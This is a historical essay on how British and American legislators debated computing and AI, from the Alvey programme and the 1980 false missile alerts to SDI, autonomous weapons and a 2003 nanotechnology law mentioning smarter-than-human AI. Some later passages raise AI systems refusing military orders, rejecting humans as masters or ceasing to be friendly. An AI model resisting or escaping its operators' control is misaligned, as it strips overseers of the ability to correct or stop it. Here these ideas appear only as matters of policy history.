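Edinburgh University's artificial intelligence department was a partner in the GEC project, so "artificial intelligence" appears in Hansard here as part of an institution's name. Bessborough said the press had called Scicon's project a "super brain". The other peers were interested in what the systems could do for industry, and none asked what it would mean for a computer to think.

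Lord Flowers, who had commissioned Lighthill's report as head of the Science Research Council, spoke next but did not mention it. He said, rather facetiously, that knowledge-based systems would "turn a word processor into a thought processor". He was enthusiastic about the programme but had two criticisms that later proved sound. He thought it pushed new technology without enough attention to the people who would use it, and he warned that without more trained staff it would become another brave venture that failed for lack of resources.

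Ministers measured progress by the number of projects and the amount of public money committed to them. By June 1984 the programme had approved 47 projects, representing £60 million of public money (Hansard, 1984). A year later the figures were 192 projects and £133 million (Hansard, 1985).

The programme eventually employed more than 5,000 people, and links between companies and universities improved. But the House of Lords appendix, drawing on a 1991 official evaluation, records less success in knowledge-based systems than in the other areas. The shortage of qualified staff persisted throughout. The evaluators also thought that one of the main reasons the programme had done so little for British competitiveness was its concentration on early-stage research. The programme's directors had expected the trade deficit in information technology to reach £1 billion by 1990, but it passed that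 figure in 1984.

A committee of officials, industrialists and academics proposed a successor to the Alvey programme. Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that the committee wanted $800 million for research and $700 million for applications. The government rejected a follow-up, and Britain had no other large national AI project in the following decades. Lack of commercial success counted heavily against Alvey, which ministers had justified as a way to beat foreign competitors.

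### "The desire to be number 1"

American legislators had a similar discussion, although their country was in a much stronger position. In November 1983 the House Science and Technology Committee held hearings on supercomputers, the fastest computers of the day. American companies had built 85 of the 87 most powerful computers then in use outside the communist world. Yet the committee's chairman, Don Fuqua of Florida, opened by speaking of "the desire to be number 1" and warned that Japan threatened the whole American computer industry, Physics Today reported in 1984.

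The magazine set Fuqua's remarks beside similar warnings from computer scientists. Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had called the Japanese threat another Pearl Harbor waiting to happen, though he said this in *Newsweek* rather than to the committee. Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983), thought the United States could beat Japan to a new breed of supercomputer but lacked the resolve. His opinion appears in an article about the hearings, which does not prove that he testified at them. Fuqua's remarks are firmer evidence, but they show only how one chairman framed the subject and are not a committee finding.

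Other parts of Congress also considered computing in terms of foreign competition. On 14 April 1983, two weeks before Jenkin's statement, the Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on a report about international competition in advanced technology. Two House committees and a subcommittee later asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical subjects, to examine American research in information technology, partly because of strong foreign competition.

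### Why nobody asked about control

In the Alvey debates, members' worries about control were about who would own the results. Garrett said that multinational companies were "snooping round this public money" and would take British knowledge home. Cryer wanted the state to own the ideas and license them. Jenkin promised to demand "clear and categorical assurances" that the work would not leak to competitors abroad.

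Nobody asked whether operators could correct or stop an intelligent machine during the statements in both Houses in April 1983 or the Lords debate of January 1984, leaving aside the last few minutes of the minister's reply in that debate.

Members may have thought the systems too weak to be dangerous, though none gave this as a reason. Lighthill's forecast would have supported that view, and so would the projects on Bessborough's list, most of which were aids to office or factory work. But several members expected a great deal of the technology. Gary Waller told the Commons that there was "probably unlimited scope" in it, and the Earl of Shannon told the Lords that the chip gave people power over industrial processes that they could not have dreamed of ten years before.

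They may instead have thought that the question belonged to another debate or committee. Parliament had discussed the control of computers elsewhere. In 1971 a member campaigning for controls on computers said, "I want the computer to be our servant, not our master" (Hansard, 1971). In the 1978 debate Oakes spoke of the need to "control and tame" computers. Departments also divided the subject among themselves. In 1988 a member asked the defence secretary to explain the purpose of the Alvey programme, which the Ministry of Defence was helping to fund. A junior minister began by saying that it was primarily a matter for the trade department (Hansard, 1988). In the United States, the committees that oversaw the armed forces also oversaw the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme and missile defence.

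This division of labour explains some of the silence, but the members who spoke of masters and servants were mainly concerned with privacy and how people used the machines. Oakes called the computer "a tool" and "no more than a means to an end", and said the danger lay in using it for the wrong purposes. Bessborough made a similar assumption in 1984 when he agreed with the Queen that computers could not generate compassion, and added that their programmers could and should have it. The most likely explanation is that members assumed a computer, however powerful, would do what its owners wanted.

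Shannon came closest to Norbert Wiener's worry about machines that work too fast for their operators to step in, though he was describing progress. He recalled that workers had once opened and closed steam engine valves by hand, and that engines that worked their own valves could run at "speeds in excess of man's ability to operate the valves". He told the peers that British industry had to be "in the battle and fighting".

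## Computers and the decision to fire, 1979 to the present

The ministers who backed the Alvey programme assumed that a computer would do what its owners wanted. American senators who oversaw nuclear weapons had already dealt with military computers that falsely showed Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980. Over the next four decades, legislators in Washington and London repeatedly debated whether a machine may decide to use force. At first they worried about malfunction. As weapons became so fast that people had almost no time to think, legislators worried more about delegating the decision to machines. They hardly ever asked whether a weapon might resist its operators.

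### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

In 1980 the United States watched for missiles with satellites that detected the heat of rocket motors and radars that tracked the missiles. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers could check NORAD's results against the original data.

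When a signal looked doubtful, duty officers at the four posts held a conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A final type of conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

Two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Barry Goldwater, investigated the system in the summer of 1980 at their chairman's request. They reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) that officers had held 78 conferences in 1979 on signals that might have meant an attack on North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Four incidents in those eighteen months escalated to a threat assessment conference.

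| Date | Cause of the conference |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch |
| 9 November 1979 | Someone inadvertently fed simulated data into NORAD's computers, which then showed a mass attack |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet troops fired four missiles in training, and one of them produced an unusual projection of where it might land |
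| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages |

The senators concentrated on the June failure. At about 2.26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

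Officers at every post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. But procedures already under way continued. A flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, near Washington, taxied into position for take-off but stayed on the ground, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

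The cause was a failed chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's test messages. NORAD constantly sent these messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning reappeared. SAC's crews went back to their aircraft and started the engines again.

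An earlier failure, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and officers recognised it at once. The senators' published report leaves it out, but the defence secretary told President Carter about it in a memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). The secretary also admitted that technicians had changed the computer program after 3 June so that it would recognise a repeat of the error, and that the program did not immediately do so on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater wrote both a classified and an unclassified version of their report, so the published text may not contain everything they knew.

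### "We are not controlled by them"

Hart and Goldwater wrote that in this episode the electronic part of the system had produced false information and "the human part correctly evaluated it". In their view, the United States had not come close to nuclear war. They wrote that the country depended on computers and fast communications, but "we are not controlled by them", because trained people judged the data at every step and only those people could order action.

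The remark about control concerns malfunction, though out of context it could be mistaken for an early discussion of machines escaping their operators. The senators used it to reassure. They expected more false alerts and relied on the staff to recognise them.

They were less comfortable about the staff's position. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They also doubted whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, or train controllers to know when to depart from one. SAC had been relying on a simple rule, under which the duty officer had to alert the bombers and their tankers on any indication of attack. After the June failures, SAC required the officer, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with the data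 coming directly from the sensors.

The old rule left little to the officer's judgment, although a person still carried it out. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's response because starting engines committed nobody to an attack, and many more steps were required before a nuclear mission. They also wanted to keep the people who judged whether an attack was real separate from those who would respond to it. Their other recommendations were mostly about management. Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and its computers went through the same purchasing procedures as machines for payroll and leave records.

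These were the views of two senators rather than the whole committee, and their reassurance depended on having time. A land-based missile took about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could take much less. The senators warned that submarine missiles might destroy many of the sensors and command posts early in an attack, so the system might work fully for only a short time. Borning (1987), writing about computer reliability and nuclear war, asked whether a country could responsibly adopt "launch-on-warning", a policy of firing its own missiles when warning systems reported an attack, before any enemy warhead had landed. Under such a policy, an error like the one of 3 June could lead a country to fire its missiles, not just start engines.

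### Missile defence and the 1984 hearing

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme into whether the United States could defend itself against nuclear missiles. It was later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and nicknamed "Star Wars". Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, record that he had not consulted his cabinet or the leaders of Congress. They were severe critics of the programme and thought it showed misplaced faith in technology. York had also been the first chief scientist of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, so he knew how such projects usually began.

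Reagan wanted to protect people rather than missile silos, which made timing the central difficulty. A missile is easiest to destroy in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its motor is burning brightly and it still carries all its warheads. It then releases the warheads along with decoys. The atmosphere eventually strips away the lighter decoys, but according to a 1985 press article in the files of the Reagan Library (2025), the warheads are by then only a minute from their targets, and a bomb exploding even at a considerable height can kill the people below. A defence of cities would therefore have to attack early. Since the missiles would be over the horizon from American ground stations for most of their course, the weapons would have to be based on hundreds of satellites and fire within seconds.

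At a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing on 25 April 1984 (*Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons*, 1984), the Democratic senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden were among those who pressed two officials on whether computers would have to act before the president could. The officials were George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

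A boost-phase defence raised a different question from the one Hart and Goldwater had examined. On 3 June 1980 the computers had supplied wrong information and officers had decided what to do about it, but a boost-phase defence might leave officers no decision to make. The officers took minutes to establish that the warning was false, and a weapon that had to fire within seconds could have acted before they finished. It would have been safe from that fault only if it took its data straight from the sensors, which showed no attack that morning.

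If an SDI computer mistook a peaceful space launch for an attack, it might destroy another country's rocket during a crisis without anyone in the White House having chosen to fire. Firing at a missile in space is a smaller act than launching a nuclear weapon, and a supporter of SDI could say that a mistaken shot would kill nobody.

A president could stay involved by approving the system in advance and setting the conditions under which it could fire. A person would then have made a decision, but without seeing the data available when the system fired. The main dispute in later debates on autonomous weapons was whether this counts as human control.

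Cooper's agency, DARPA, was also paying for much of America's research on AI. In 1983 it began Strategic Computing, a programme that had disappeared ten years later (Roland, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The programme sought to apply AI to military uses, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In its published plan, DARPA had already raised the issue the senators were asking about. It gave missile defence as an extreme case, in which systems would have to react so fast that people would probably rely on automation almost completely.

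*Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (Jacky, 2023), a collection of Jacky's own articles from the period, describes Strategic Computing as a separate project from SDI. So a 1984 passage in the record about computers and missile defence may have nothing to do with AI as researchers used the term, even when the speaker is the director of an agency that funded AI.

### The software dispute of 1985

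If a missile defence had to act without waiting for the president's decision, its software had to work the first time. By 1985 computer scientists were arguing in public about whether anyone could write such software. That summer David Parnas, a software engineering specialist, resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative. He argued that programmers could not know in advance what an attack would look like, could not test the system under real conditions, and would have no time to repair it during a battle that lasted minutes. Supporters of the programme replied that designers could divide the defence into many loosely connected parts, so that an error in one would not disable the others.

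The argument spread quickly. Jacky's article appeared in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, and he believes it was the first in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. On 28 August the electronic newsletter RISKS Forum (1985) printed an exchange on SDI whose contributors included Parnas and John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had reviewed Lighthill's report. The same issue had an item titled "Can a Computer Declare War?".

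Late that year a computer scientist at Berkeley circulated a petition among colleagues, reprinted in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. The signatories noted that Congress was considering a huge expansion of SDI, which would bring money to university scientists, and called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise". They thought no defence could be reliable enough to protect the population against a Soviet first strike.

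The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress but did not need a committee to endorse its conclusions, reached a similar view in 1988 after a study of almost two years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, the office concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used against a Soviet nuclear attack. It also doubted that programmers could produce the necessary software in the foreseeable future.

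The critics all feared that the software would malfunction, either by missing real missiles or by failing under pressure. None of their objections depended on the software having aims of its own. Their doubts also bear on delegation, because it is harder to defend handing a decision to a machine that nobody can test beforehand. The United States never built the system, so the senators' question about the president remained hypothetical.

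### The Commons debate of June 2013

The same question came up again in Britain, about smaller weapons, on 26 March 2013, when peers questioned Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, about autonomous weapons. Astor told them that the United Kingdom complied fully with national and international law (Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013)). He also assured them that the operation of weapons would always be under human control, which ministers would often repeat.

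On 17 June 2013 the Labour MP Nia Griffith asked about "lethal autonomous robotics", or killer robots, in an adjournment debate, a short debate at the end of the day's business in which a member raises a subject and a minister replies. She took her definition from a recent report to the United Nations by Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. It described weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." (Hansard (2013)).

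Griffith objected mainly on moral grounds. She said law and custom assumed that a human would make every decision to kill, and these weapons would end that practice. It would be unclear who was legally responsible for a death if a person had activated the robot but nobody had chosen the target. She doubted that a robot could ever apply the rules of war on distinction and proportionality, because doing so requires understanding context. Countries that could fight without risking their own soldiers might also come to treat war as normal. She asked the government to support a moratorium, which the United Kingdom alone had opposed at the Human Rights Council in Geneva.

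Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, accepted the definition and much of the worry. He said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", and that such systems were unlikely to exist for many years, if ever. But he would not turn the policy into a moratorium. He argued that robots would be unable to comply with humanitarian law, so existing law should already prevent anyone from developing them. Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat, wanted an explicit ban because the law dated from before anyone could imagine these weapons.

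Later in the same speech, Burt said that Britain had "no plans at present" to develop the weapons, a weaker commitment than his earlier statement that it had no intention of doing so. The change may have been a slip, but it deserves more attention than usual because Griffith had sent him her speech that afternoon and he had discussed it with officials.

Paul Flynn, another Labour member, said that a peer with long experience of the Navy had described a weapon already in service that worked entirely automatically once someone had set its parameters. He asked how that differed from a fully autonomous weapon. Burt answered that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". A ship under missile attack could not have an operator pressing a button every second, so the system fired by itself. The weapons that Griffith feared would also choose their own targets.

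This answer shows how much the official idea of human control could include. For Hart and Goldwater, it meant that people examined the data at every step and could refuse to act. For Burt it was enough, at least in a defensive system, that a person had set the limits beforehand. A president might have adopted the same solution for missile defence. It may be sensible for a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, but a minister who says "always under human control" could mean either arrangement. The line Burt drew is also hard to maintain, because a system that identifies incoming missiles and fires at them is already selecting targets within its parameters.

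### Committee findings and nuclear launch laws since 2023

In 2023 the House of Lords set up a select committee on the subject, chaired by Lord Lisvane. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, appeared on 1 December. The committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, to ensure human control throughout such a weapon's life, and to lead international efforts to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Where Griffith had been one member speaking late in the evening, a committee with members from several parties now agreed on the need for human control and extended it to nuclear weapons.

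The government promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, but it declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. The dispute over a definition mattered in practice because, without one, Parliament and others could not easily check the government's claim to have no fully autonomous weapons.

American legislators concentrated on the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 26 April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, all Democrats except Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have forbidden the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to choose targets for one, with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Its definition of an autonomous weapon closely followed one from a 2012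 Pentagon directive, which Griffith had read to the Commons ten years before. Congress did not pass the bill.

A milder version of the principle became law. The defence authorisation act that President Biden signed in December 2024 makes it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Biden had questioned Keyworth and Cooper about the same principle forty years earlier. Both chambers approved the provision, but it only states a policy, whereas Markey's bill would have cut off funding. Another section of the act requires the defence secretary to report annually on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

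These laws and bills deal with the last step, the order to fire. A president who personally gives that order may still be relying on software's assessment, in the few minutes that Hart and Goldwater worried about. The Lords committee's proposal was wider because command, control and communications include the warning systems that failed in 1980.

In the Commons, ministers had started to discuss autonomous weapons as something Britain needed. On 30 June 2025 Markus Campbell-Savours asked how the government would limit the harm these weapons might do. He said a recent defence review had stressed their importance for British forces, while warning that competitors were unlikely to share British ethical standards. Luke Pollard, for the Ministry of Defence, replied that adversaries might use AI "in malign ways" but that Britain would keep to its legal obligations and the values of its society (Hansard's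 *Autonomous Weapons Systems*). He said talks on lethal autonomy were continuing at the United Nations and elsewhere. Both speakers presented other countries as the source of danger and treated the weapons as equipment.

### Delegation and loss of control

In nearly all of this material, people choose to hand over a decision. Governments buy the weapon, officers set its parameters and somebody turns it on. If they regret it, they can change the rules, as SAC did after June 1980, or withdraw the weapon. Legislators could therefore respond with moratoriums, policy statements and spending limits. A law can stop officials from giving a launch decision to a computer, but it would be much less useful against a computer that resisted them.

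Speed makes the distinction harder to apply. Even if people can forbid a machine to make further decisions, they cannot recall one it made two seconds ago. A missile defence that fired by mistake would have fitted Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning fairly well, because its operators would have lost their chance to intervene, though the machine would have done nothing to keep them out. The senators of 1984 were closer to his argument than any British speaker of the 1950s, but they asked Keyworth and Cooper about the president's authority.

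Griffith came closest to moving from one concern to the other. She warned that robots might be hacked and turned against the state that owned them, that they might malfunction, and that the vagueness of the rules of war could lead to "undesired and unexpected behaviour". But a hacked robot is under another person's control. In the other two cases the machine cannot do its job properly, and she did not suggest that it would resist an order to stop.

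She also quoted Heyns's prediction that, if governments did nothing, "the matter will, quite literally, be taken out of human hands". Heyns was explaining why governments should pause before an arms race and heavy investment made a pause impossible. He feared that they would give the decision to machines because their rivals were doing so, although a search for early warnings about loss of control would probably pick out his sentence first.

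Neither Hart and Goldwater's report nor the 2013 debate describes a weapon that works against its operators. Members assumed that an autonomous weapon would obey whoever set it up, and many of their objections depended on that assumption. Griffith, for example, feared that a government could eliminate "troublemakers" anywhere in the world at the touch of a button, which would require a robot that followed orders. At a House roundtable in 2026, a member feared instead that AI would refuse military orders.

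## Smarter-than-human AI in a US nanotechnology law, 2003 to 2008

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, told the House on 17 May 2000 that engineers might one day build machines much smarter than people, and that these machines "may or may not regard us as their appropriate peers or masters". He was questioning an assumption, made by members who debated autonomous weapons, that a machine would obey whoever set it up.

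In December 2003 President Bush signed a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. It lists "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns the federal research programme must consider. That wording probably came from Sherman.

### The speech of May 2000

Sherman raised the subject in the last few minutes of an evening speech that also covered trade with China and the World Bank. He said his staff had advised against it because he would be the only one talking about it and would "look weird". His surname does not appear on the page of the Congressional Record (2000) that contains this passage. But the speaker quotes his staff calling him "Brad", Sherman had speaking time that day, and he made much the same argument in 2003, so the attribution is fairly safe.

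He called his topic "engineered intelligence", which covered genetic engineering as well as computers. He expected biologists to be able, within 20 to 50 years, to create a being more intelligent than any human who had ever lived, and he thought computer engineers might do it first. He also worried about creatures and machines slightly less intelligent than people, because some people would see them as useful tools and others as slaves with a claim to constitutional rights.

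Sherman cited the history of nuclear weapons to argue for acting early. Albert Einstein and others had told President Roosevelt about the potential of nuclear science only a few years before the bomb existed, and he thought the science had then moved faster than the ethics. Sherman said he planned to introduce a bill for a national commission on engineered intelligence, though he admitted the topic had him "stumped".

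### From small machines to artificial minds

Sherman spoke a month after *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species", and wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Sherman mentioned a book about thinking machines capable of spirituality, almost certainly *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he did not mention Joy.

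Both men's ideas came before the House Science Committee at a hearing on 9 April 2003. The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), opens with a briefing paper in which the staff summarised Joy's essay, including his fear that several technologies would converge to produce tiny, intelligent robots that copied themselves. The staff added that many experts thought this better suited to science fiction, but credited Joy with starting a debate. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, had since brought the idea to a wider public.

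People called the extreme version of this fear "gray goo", a mass of self-copying robots that would consume the world. Sherwood Boehlert, the committee's Republican chairman, said he did not share it. He had called the hearing partly to discuss his own bill, H.R. 766, which would fund nanotechnology research and some study of "societal and ethical concerns". The version he introduced in February did not mention human or artificial intelligence.

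Kurzweil was one of four witnesses. The others were Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University who studied the environmental effects of very small particles; Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with the long-term effects of nanotechnology.

Kurzweil's written testimony shows why a hearing on nanotechnology also dealt with AI. He calculated that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 175 in volume. At that rate most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, and he expected nanotechnology to provide both the hardware and the software for an artificial mind.

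Kurzweil began his hardware argument by estimating that the brain has a hundred trillion connections, each making about 200 calculations a second, for a total of roughly 20 million billion calculations a second. He argued that engineers would soon be unable to fit many more transistors on a flat chip, but could build three-dimensional circuits from carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. One cubic inch of this circuitry, he wrote, would be a million times more powerful than a brain.

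A fast computer would still need to be programmed to think. Kurzweil proposed sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to scan it from inside. Engineers could then work out how the brain produced intelligence and copy its methods. He predicted that machine intelligence would vastly exceed biological intelligence well before the middle of the century.

Kurzweil welcomed this. He expected people to merge with their machines and thought the result should still count as human. But he also described the last of Joy's three dangers, robots more intelligent than people, which would come after engineered diseases and self-copying machines. He asked whether anyone could be sure such robots would stay "reliably friendly to mere humans".

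He did not answer that question. He said he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies and had helped bring them to Joy's attention, but he rejected Joy's remedy of abandoning whole fields of research, which he thought would drive the work underground. He proposed safeguards against uncontrolled copying and engineered diseases, but none against a robot that had stopped being friendly. A tiny machine, for example, might have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer each time, so that its owners could cut it off.

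The passage about friendly robots also appears only in his written statement. In his opening remarks to the committee, he mentioned AI once, as a technology that would increasingly overlap with nanotechnology. Members who only listened would have heard about viruses, pollution and self-copying machines, but not about robots turning against people.

### Sherman questions the witnesses

Sherman was the member who raised the subject aloud. He praised the witnesses for recognising that nanotechnology might bring "new orders of intelligence". He called intelligence the most explosive thing in the universe, more explosive than nuclear fusion, because it had given people fusion. He returned to Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and said that intelligence had last increased about 100,000 years ago, when Cro-Magnons met Neanderthals. People might soon look at new entities, he said, and wonder whether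 the next intelligence was their "prodigy" (probably a mistake for "progeny"), their competitor or a bit of both.

He then asked each witness how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. Kurzweil said 26, which would be 2029. Colvin said 45. Peterson said 25 to 30 and was surprised that the question would come up there. Winner hoped it would never happen, and asked why the public should pay for research intended to produce a "successor species" to human beings.

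Few of Sherman's colleagues pursued the subject. Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, asked Colvin whether nanotechnology researchers were really trying to create a successor to humanity, since talk of it would frighten people. She replied that such possibilities were too distant to study accurately and that the health effects of particles already on sale, such as those in sunscreens, mattered more. David Wu of Oregon doubted that anyone could build a small self-copying machine when nobody had yet built a large one.

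Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, made the sharpest objection. He thought the witnesses wanted to put "sociology and literature majors" in charge of engineers. He was objecting to social research on technology in general, and nobody at the hearing argued for leaving AI out of such research.

### How the words entered the law

The Science Committee met on 1 May to amend H.R. 766. It accepted an amendment from Sherman that said research on societal and ethical concerns would include the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). SpaceNews also listed the amendment.

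| Date in 2003 | Text | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | H.R. 766, as Boehlert introduced it | Societal and ethical concerns, with no mention of intelligence |
| 1 May | Sherman's amendment to H.R. 766 in committee | The possible development of nonhuman intelligence |
| 18 November | S. 189, as the Senate passed it | Enhanced human intelligence, and AI that exceeds human capacity |
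| 3 December | Public Law 108-153, as the president signed it | The same as S. 189 |

Sherman also wanted the government to spend 5 per cent of its nanotechnology research budget on societal and ethical questions. Colvin had recommended this share at the hearing, where she guessed that less than 1 per cent of nearly a billion dollars a year went to such work. Sherman told the committee that nanotechnology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology" and that lawmakers should look at its social implications before the science arrived. Bell supported the proposal, according to *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The members argued at length over whether to fix an amount, then voted the proposal down.

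These press accounts report no objection to the words about nonhuman intelligence and no speech in their favour. The arguments for them are the ones Sherman had made at the April hearing. But trade journalists summarise, and they could easily have left out a brief objection. The House Committee on Science later printed its proceedings on H.R. 766 in its *Compilation of Markups* (2004), which is better evidence of what members said about the amendment.

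The full House debated the bill on 7 May. Boehlert said there was already broad agreement on nanotechnology. Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, called some concerns about it "more in the realm of science fiction" and contrasted them with the real issue of how tiny particles might affect health and the environment. He credited Sherman and Bell with another committee amendment, which required annual reports on the government's work on societal and ethical concerns. Neither Boehlert nor Hall mentioned nonhuman intelligence in the opening speeches printed in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to a summary by NIH, the federal medical research agency, also titled *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

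Congress enacted the Senate's bill, S. 189, rather than Boehlert's. Instead of using Sherman's phrase, the text the Senate passed refers to the possibility that nanotechnology could help people enhance their own intelligence and develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Someone either rewrote his words between May and November or arrived at a similar idea independently. Sherman is the most likely source, because his amendment came first and covered the same subject, but the printed bills do not show who chose the final wording.

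The Senate took up S. 189 by unanimous consent, and the Congressional Record's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* shows no objection. Senators use this procedure for bills that nobody wants to hold up. No senator tried to stop this popular research programme, but senators may not have noticed the bill's phrase about smarter-than-human AI. The House passed the same text two days later.

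### What the clause required

The clause is in the section that requires the president to set up a national nanotechnology programme. Under the wording in the U.S. Code (2018), the programme must ensure that "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" are considered as the technology develops. The clause gives two examples of these concerns, one of which is AI beyond human capacity. No earlier statute described here had classed such AI as a concern.

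In practice, the clause only required officials to ensure that the concern was considered. It gave them no power to stop a project, and it did not define AI or explain how to tell when a system had exceeded human capacity. The 2025 and 2026 bills that define superintelligence are more precise. The clause also covered AI only as a possible use of nanotechnology, so a company that wrote a dangerous program for ordinary computers would have had no obvious reason to consult it.

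Even that limit was uncertain, because Kurzweil had told the committee that some definitions of nanotechnology included any device with key features smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and that electronics already had features that small. By those definitions, an ordinary computer chip was nanotechnology, and the clause could apply to most AI. But the members had been discussing particles, medical devices and molecular machines, so they probably did not mean to cover the whole computer industry.

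AI appears a second time in the Act, in a section commissioning outside reviews of the programme. Congress named six topics there, which the U.S. Code lists as:

- self-replicating machines or devices at the nanoscale
- the release of such machines in natural environments
- encryption
- the development of defensive technologies
- the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence
- the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence.

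The last item does not mention exceeding human capacity, so reviewers could have satisfied it by discussing faster chips. Congress wanted the first results by 10 June 2005 and further reviews every three years. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published the first review in 2006. Its conclusions were advice to Congress and are not evidence of what members of Congress believed.

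The Act authorised money for the agencies only up to the 2008 financial year, but many of its other provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The clause on AI was still in the U.S. Code in 2018, fifteen years after Congress passed it.

### A successor species and loss of control

Sherman returned to the subject again in June 2008, when he chaired a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on human modification technologies, the biological side of what he had called engineered intelligence. Foreign affairs was a natural place to raise it because he had been comparing the problem to nuclear weapons and had said in 2000 that it would need international agreements as well as laws.

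He argued in 2000 and 2003 that people were about to create an intelligence higher than their own and that nobody knew how it would regard them. He wanted governments to think about this well in advance because ethics and law take longer than science. He supported the argument with the example of the Neanderthals, who died out after a more capable species arrived.

Sherman feared that something better would replace humanity. This could happen through competition, or even with people's agreement if they chose to turn themselves into something else. His fear resembles loss of control in one important respect, because a machine that does not accept people as its masters might well refuse their orders. But Sherman did not describe operators trying and failing to correct or switch off a system. The comparison with prehistory does not fit that situation either, because the Neanderthals had not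 built the Cro-Magnons or given them instructions, and so had no control to lose.

His concern also extended beyond AI to engineered animals and people with enhanced brains, and it included the possibility that humans would mistreat their creations. At the hearing, he and Kurzweil discussed whether a self-aware, ambitious entity that replaced people would count as human. Kurzweil thought it would, in which case there would be less to fear. Winner disagreed and said that most of the six billion people then alive might like a say in the matter.

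These speeches do not discuss misalignment. Sherman wondered what attitude a machine would take towards people, but not whether engineers could give it the aims they intended. Kurzweil's line about robots remaining "reliably friendly" came closer to the idea, because it suggested that a machine might start with acceptable aims and later depart from them.

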